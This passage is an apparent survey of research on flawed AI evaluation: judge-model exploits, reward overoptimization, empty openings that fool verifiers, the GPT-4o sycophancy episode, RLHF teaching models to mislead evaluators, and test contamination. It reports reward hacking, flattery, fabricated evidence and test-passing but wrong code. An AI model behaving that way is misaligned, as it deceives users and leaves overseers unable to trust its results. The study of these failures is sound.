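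Anyone who read one of the null model's replies would see that something was wrong. The researchers present it as a proof of concept and don't claim that any developer has submitted such text to a leaderboard. The text is easier to hide in a real answer, though. Adding it to ordinary GPT-3.5 answers raised their win rates above 90% in the tests with Llama judges, and the researchers expect that a determined cheat could write something less conspicuous.

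### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge model can also be unfair to honest entrants when it evaluates its own output against theirs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) collected summaries of 2,000 news articles, written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed each model one of its own summaries next to one from another source and asked which was better. In separate trials, they asked which one the model had written. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

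All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. Their summaries may have been better, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the preference. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's for 60% of articles, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's for 55%. If both applied the same standard, the two figures would add up to 100%, because every win for one is a loss for the other. They add up to 115%, so for some articles both models must have preferred their own summary. The real totals also exceeded 100%.

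Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition drives the preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favoured them. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs.

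This is decent evidence that a judge's belief about who wrote a text can affect its verdict. It doesn't show how much of the preference is undeserved, because the researchers had no independent measure of which summaries were better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises the same objection to this kind of study.

Self-preference has often been smaller than the differences between models. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. But it also gave weaker models higher win rates than the other judges did, and it still ranked itself below Claude. A bias of this size matters mainly when two models perform about equally well.

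### Preference leakage

Excluding the judge from the competition doesn't solve the problem if other entrants have learned to write like it. Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's answers, then use that stronger model to judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the unearned points a model gets when its judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. The judge and the data-writing model may be the same, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

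To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, which produced three "students" that differed only in their teacher. They did this for both Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, using versions without chat training so that no other model's style would interfere. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts.

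Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let A_i be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for a pair of teachers is

PLS = ½ · [(W(i, i) − A_i)/A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j)/A_j]

For example, suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the average, or 20% in relative terms. If there are no ties, Gemini favors its own student by the same amount, so the score is 20%.

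| Pair of teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The largest score, 27.9%, is enough to decide a ranking. If two student models were evenly matched on average, each would win about 64% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 36% when the other model's teacher was.

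GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage. Perhaps neither was biased towards its student, or perhaps they had similar preferences and each overrated the other's student as much as its own, which the score would not detect. The score measures only how far two judges differ, not which is closer to human opinion.

Leakage increased with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was worst for the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features such as formatting. Outsiders would have trouble correcting for this because developers seldom disclose which models' answers they trained on.

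*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model or model family purely for judging, but notes that this may not be enough, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Another option is to combine judges. In Li, Chiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than Arena voters did and Anthropic's lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced this bias and raised the correlation with the Arena from 93.2% to 96.5%.

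### Tests of more recent judges

Most of these results come from judges released in 2023 and 2024. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer of two answers really was more complete, every judge recognized this in 88% to 100% of cases. Most still favored longer answers in general, with the exception of Claude Sonnet 4, which favored shorter ones. Both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked answers down for filler. Self-preference varied between judges, and they did not consistently favor answers from their own model family.

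The results are less encouraging for judges that compare answers about images. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases named in 2023. Some judges changed their verdicts much more than others when the answers were reordered. As a group, the judges were even more vulnerable to a wordier version of the same answer than to reordering, and they tended to score their own answers higher.

Padding has therefore become less effective against some judges, though the tests differ too much to say by how much. Most of the padded lists already failed against GPT-4 in 2023. Position bias persists, but running each comparison in both orders still corrects most of it. Self-preference also persists, and it is too unpredictable to correct with a single adjustment. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The five judges differed even in the direction of their length bias, so a developer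 can't assume that a new judge behaves like an old one.

### Good at ranking, easy to fool

Defenders of judge models can accept the null model result and still use the judges. On AlpacaEval data, Llama 3 70B agreed with the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 (69.2%) and slightly more often than a single human (65.7%). The same model chose the optimized fixed reply over real answers more than 90% of the time. These results are compatible because the agreement figure covers only answers from ordinary chatbots.

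Length bias was also hard to see in ordinary data. According to figures that Zheng, Pang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 preferred the longer of two answers 68% of the time, compared with 64% for people. That difference looks small, but the bias became a serious problem when developers could raise a win rate by half just by asking the model for more detail.

How far to trust a judge therefore depends on how the answers were produced. A customer comparing five existing models on its own questions is unlikely to encounter text designed for the judge, provided that nobody built the models with that judge in mind. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judges for this sort of work, either to screen answers before people look at them or to check frequently that an update hasn't made a product worse. It also warns that developers who can see the judge's criteria can tailor their system's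 answers to those criteria without improving the answers.

Using a judge model is riskier on a public leaderboard, because entrants can usually find out which model is the judge and what its instructions are, and can query it as often as they can afford. Zheng, Pang and colleagues needed no other access. A developer can also exploit a judge without intending to. If they automatically generate many versions of a model and keep those the judge scores highest, this process can find the judge's weaknesses by itself. Judges get fooled in the same way when their scores are used in training.

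If people read a random sample of each entrant's answers, they would notice anything as crude as the null model. They would be less likely to catch a model that had only learned to sound thorough, because they may like such answers too.

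## Judge models and user ratings as training rewards

The evaluators described so far rank finished models, but developers also use evaluators to train new ones, usually through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, an evaluator scores the answer, and a program adjusts the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. After thousands of rounds, the model has learned to produce whatever earns a high score, even if that means exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

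People can't score millions of answers, so developers usually ask them to compare a smaller number of pairs and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its main danger is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

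### A reward model standing in for people

Researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage to find where overoptimization begins, and asking people each time would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores along the way.

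They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. This resembles releasing the best of several private variants, but it selects single answers and leaves the model unchanged. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

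One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy choosing among ten answers picked "A sponge", the correct answer. It picked one about a tornado that "stirs up winds full of sharp debris" when choosing among 100. Between the two picks, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

But results for a single prompt are noisy. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a larger reward model, whose scores may also differ from what people want.

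### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot the scores against how far optimization has moved the answers away from those of the original model. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized one gives it with probability π(y), then

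KL = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the optimized model's answers

The KL is zero if both models behave identically. If the optimized model always gives an answer that the original gave once in 1,000 attempts, the KL is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

For best-of-n selection, the KL depends only on n. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. Best-of-n selection multiplies that answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), so the KL is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the selected answers. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives

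KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Since the KL behaves like a squared distance, the researchers use its square root, d. The curves that best fit the gold score R are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly the curve bends down. The second curve is probably inaccurate close to d = 0, where it would be infinitely steep.

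The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold score returns to its starting value.

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. These are made-up values, with scores measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

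| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Ten answers are enough for five-sixths of the possible gain. Going from 148 answers to 60,000 means generating about 400 times as many and loses a third of the gain, but a developer who looked only at the proxy score would see steady improvement. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the starting point. Larger proxies had smaller β's, so they could be optimized further before the gain began to shrink.

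For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe with one method is a poor guide to what is safe with the other. When the researchers compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

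Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

### Why the gold score falls

Regressional errors of ordinary size slow the rise in true quality but don't reverse it, so luck alone can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

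They did not expect to see adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to deliberately manipulate a proxy. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can do so.

Many developers penalize a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The researchers suspect that this result depends on the training settings. More preference data helped once a proxy had at least 2,000 comparisons to learn from. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than guessing.

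Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through training and build a new reward model from them. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model each time, and α and β stay the same. The total gold score is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This exceeds the result of a single stage by βd ln k. The researchers derived this gain from the formula but did not test it. It can't continue indefinitely, because the formula breaks down at very short distances.

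### What later work confirmed and revised

Direct alignment methods train the language model on people's preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. The researchers used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for either formula. Correcting for length during training did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

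Neither study gives a clear rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true qualities of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If people have made M comparisons and the developer allows a KL of at most K, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

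Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average. Singh and colleagues used the same approximation for private variants. Optimizing beyond a KL of about ln(pM) brings no further gain in this model, and in practice it risks overoptimization.

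Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 1,000 training prompts from Arena users. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Formulas based on M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), so the precise form is less certain.

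If gains are proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%, and doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. The rule sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't describe how fast quality falls after the peak. The tests involved no human judgments, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the proxy's scores.

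Aouad and colleagues cite two other remedies: lowering a reward model's score where the model is uncertain, and combining several reward models. In one of the cited studies, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

### A training run that collapsed into empty openings

Quality declined gradually in these experiments, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed completely, even though the judge was given the correct answers. For each question, the judge received a reference answer and the model's response, and replied YES if they matched and NO if they didn't. The model earned a reward of 1 for each YES and 0 for each NO.

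The model stopped answering the questions. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution", "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept returning YES. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same time.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer, so every YES was a false positive. The responses included these openings, the word for "solution" in three other languages, single punctuation marks and a blank space. The questions came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general knowledge. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one collection.

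| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for this task | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The rates varied a lot between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 0.7% of the empty responses on one general collection, but on a set of high-school competition problems it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. The general-purpose judges made these mistakes despite instructions to reply NO to an unclear or incomplete solution.

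An ordinary quality check would have missed the problem. On real responses, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.88 for agreement with people, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Llama 3 70B scored 0.81. As with the null model, this agreement was measured only on ordinary answers.

Using a larger judge did not reliably help. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models had good agreement and few false positives, but false-positive rates rose again at 32B and 72B. Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72B model's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

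Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced false positives much more in mathematics than in open-ended reasoning. On school arithmetic, the 72B model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge given the question may solve it, find that its own answer matches the reference, and mark the response correct for that reason. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

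### Teaching the judge to reject them

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on examples of empty openings. They started with 160,000 judged responses from an earlier project. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it NO. In a typical opening, GPT-4o-mini wrote that to solve the problem, "we need to find the mode, median, and average". The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B on all 180,000 examples.

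The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% at worst, although none of the ten had been in its training data. It agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from training on the original 160,000 responses. The earlier project had trained the same base model on those alone, which lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the 20,000 openings made the clearest difference to the highest rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

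The near-zero rates also cover only ten fixed responses. A model in training would try many others, and some may still fool the judge. When the researchers looked for phrases similar to the known ones, GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as an answer to 16.1% of the arithmetic questions. They also recommend studying phrases that usually end a solution, such as those suggesting that the writer has checked the work.

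### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anyone who read a few responses from the collapsed run would have noticed the problem. OpenAI noticed a less obvious failure only after release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it introduced an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

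Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to make answers look preferable without improving them, which is a form of gaming.

OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison called the first explanation "relatively thin". He welcomed the second, a longer one dated 2 May, and compared it to the report a company writes after an outage.

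According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the main signal still scores honest answers higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 90% and the ratings 10%, the honest answer gets the higher combined reward, 0.77 to 0.72. If the weights are 70% and 30%, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.71, and training will make the model more flattering.

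The thumbs signal is a likely cause of the sycophancy, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gave no figures for the separate effects. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually and called its explanation an early assessment.

The two accounts also describe the ratings differently. The first presents thumbs data as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the second says the update introduced it as an additional reward. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second account to mean the reward was new. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

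### Why the tests before launch did not stop it

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI's account doesn't say this.) OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the measured results, and it launched the update.

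The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will score higher in both training and the test. The testers' impressions were vaguer but depended less on the new reward.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results were good.

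Those measures depend on someone recognizing the bad behaviour. Many users did so in this case, probably because flattery that seems pleasant in a single answer becomes irritating over several days.

### Approval without correctness

Wrong answers are harder to recognize when the question is hard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such answers more convincing. The tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

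In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. In the programming task, a model wrote short programs. There was too little human data to train a reward model for these, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests. They had observed that people check programs similarly, using two or three simple tests of their own.

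The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge the model's answers. These evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
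|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more of the answers after RLHF, but hardly more of them were correct. In the first row, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong after training, which is worse than random guessing. The second row is directly relevant to the Arena because it shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on Arena visitors' preferences and then tests it on questions that take effort to check.

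Both versions of the reading model invented evidence for wrong answers. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, or the model switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their errors were subtler. In one case the trained model invented a passage of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

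The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

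Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The problem was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the task and reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

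The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the reading results, because its training reward came from two simple tests. However, the researchers found that this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The study also used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and hurried evaluators. People with no time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so humans could find the errors given enough time. But people who vote on the Arena or press a thumbs-up button will rarely spend even three minutes checking, and a more capable model could make its errors harder to find.

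Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically, with a probe that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared, and a similar probe separated that model's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly. On the model that had learned through RLHF to mislead people, the probe did little better than guessing.

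## GSM8K, GSM1k and MATH-500: test questions in the training data

Fixed benchmarks are graded against an answer key, which a model can't flatter or mislead, so they avoid many of the problems that voters and judge models have. Their main weakness is contamination, and two of the most closely studied cases involve the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500.

### Degrees of contamination

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from altered ones, such as a paraphrase or the same question with text added in front. Translations are harder to find, because a Chinese version of an English question shares hardly any words with the original. A model also learns more from a question with a worked solution than from the question alone.

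A model that can search the web may find the questions and answers during the test, even if its training data didn't include them. Developers can block the sites they know about, but they can't block every copy.

A model may also have trained on the same kind of task without seeing any of the test questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out how to solve a new problem, while the second may only have to continue a familiar pattern.

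*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that this kind of practice makes models hard to compare, though it isn't cheating. On GSM8K and MMLU, newer models clearly outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared, so much of the apparent progress had come from preparing for this type of test.

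### A newly written twin of GSM8K

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were scoring over 95%. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this was memorization, using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind written by people. A model that has memorized GSM8K questions should do worse on the new ones. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training and test data to AI developers.

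The comparison is fair only if the new test is no harder than the old one. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Someone else then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a further review left 1,375 of the 2,108 problems. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

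The researchers checked in several ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. They paid 19 people to find the odd one out in sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. These people were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier. The researchers also tested two models whose training data was older than GSM8K, and each scored about the same on both tests. But one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either test, which weakens this last check.

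Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
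| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

For a model that scores about 80%, chance produces a gap of more than three points about one time in twenty, so the smaller drops mean little individually. The pattern across model families is stronger evidence. Nearly all the Phi models from Microsoft and the models from the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both tests.

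The drops also depend on the prompt. Changing the worked examples before each question shrank Llama 3 8B's drop from 6.2 points to 2.3, but Math-Shepherd's stayed above 7, and the general pattern across model families remained the same.

### Why the leading models hardly dropped

Zhang and colleagues suggest that either leading developers filter their training data more carefully, or their models are good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

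A strong model also has less to gain from memory. Suppose a model can solve a share s of new problems and has memorized the answers to a share m of the test, chosen at random. Memory helps only with the problems it would otherwise have missed, so

gap = m(1 − s)

Yi-6B-Chat solved 35.7% of the new problems, so memorizing about 12% of GSM8K would explain its eight-point gap. If GPT-4o had memorized the same share, its gap would be only 0.9 points, too small for a test of this size to detect. GPT-4o's result is therefore good evidence that it can do school arithmetic, but only weak evidence that GSM8K was not in its training data.

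Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, but the model still got half of GSM1k right, close to the score of Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times as large.

### Memory explains only part of the drop

If memory caused the drops, the models that dropped most should also be the ones most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the average log-probability per character,

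(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters in a problem, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A higher value means the model predicts the text better.

The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was a modest 0.36. (The paper's main text gives 0.36 as the correlation, but the abstract gives it as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.) Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version gave it the highest, yet their drops were almost the same. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and includes a few GSM8K problems, gave the text a high probability but showed hardly any drop.

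Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, but it assigned fairly low probability to the text of the GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used to train it, which was built from synthetic data, passed on correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. A developer can also overfit a test by saving many versions of a model during training and releasing the one that scores best on the test. Searching the training data would not reveal this best-of-N selection.

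### Random rewards and MATH-500

MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems from a set published in 2021. By 2025 researchers were using it to judge new methods of reinforcement learning, which usually reward a model for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with much worse ones to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

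| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Only answers that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, as the instructions required | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They rarely helped Llama models or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made those models worse.

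The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which was newer than all the models' training data, all rewards except those for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

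### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had seen MATH-500 during training (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). They cut off each problem partway through and asked the models to continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

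The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after reading the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

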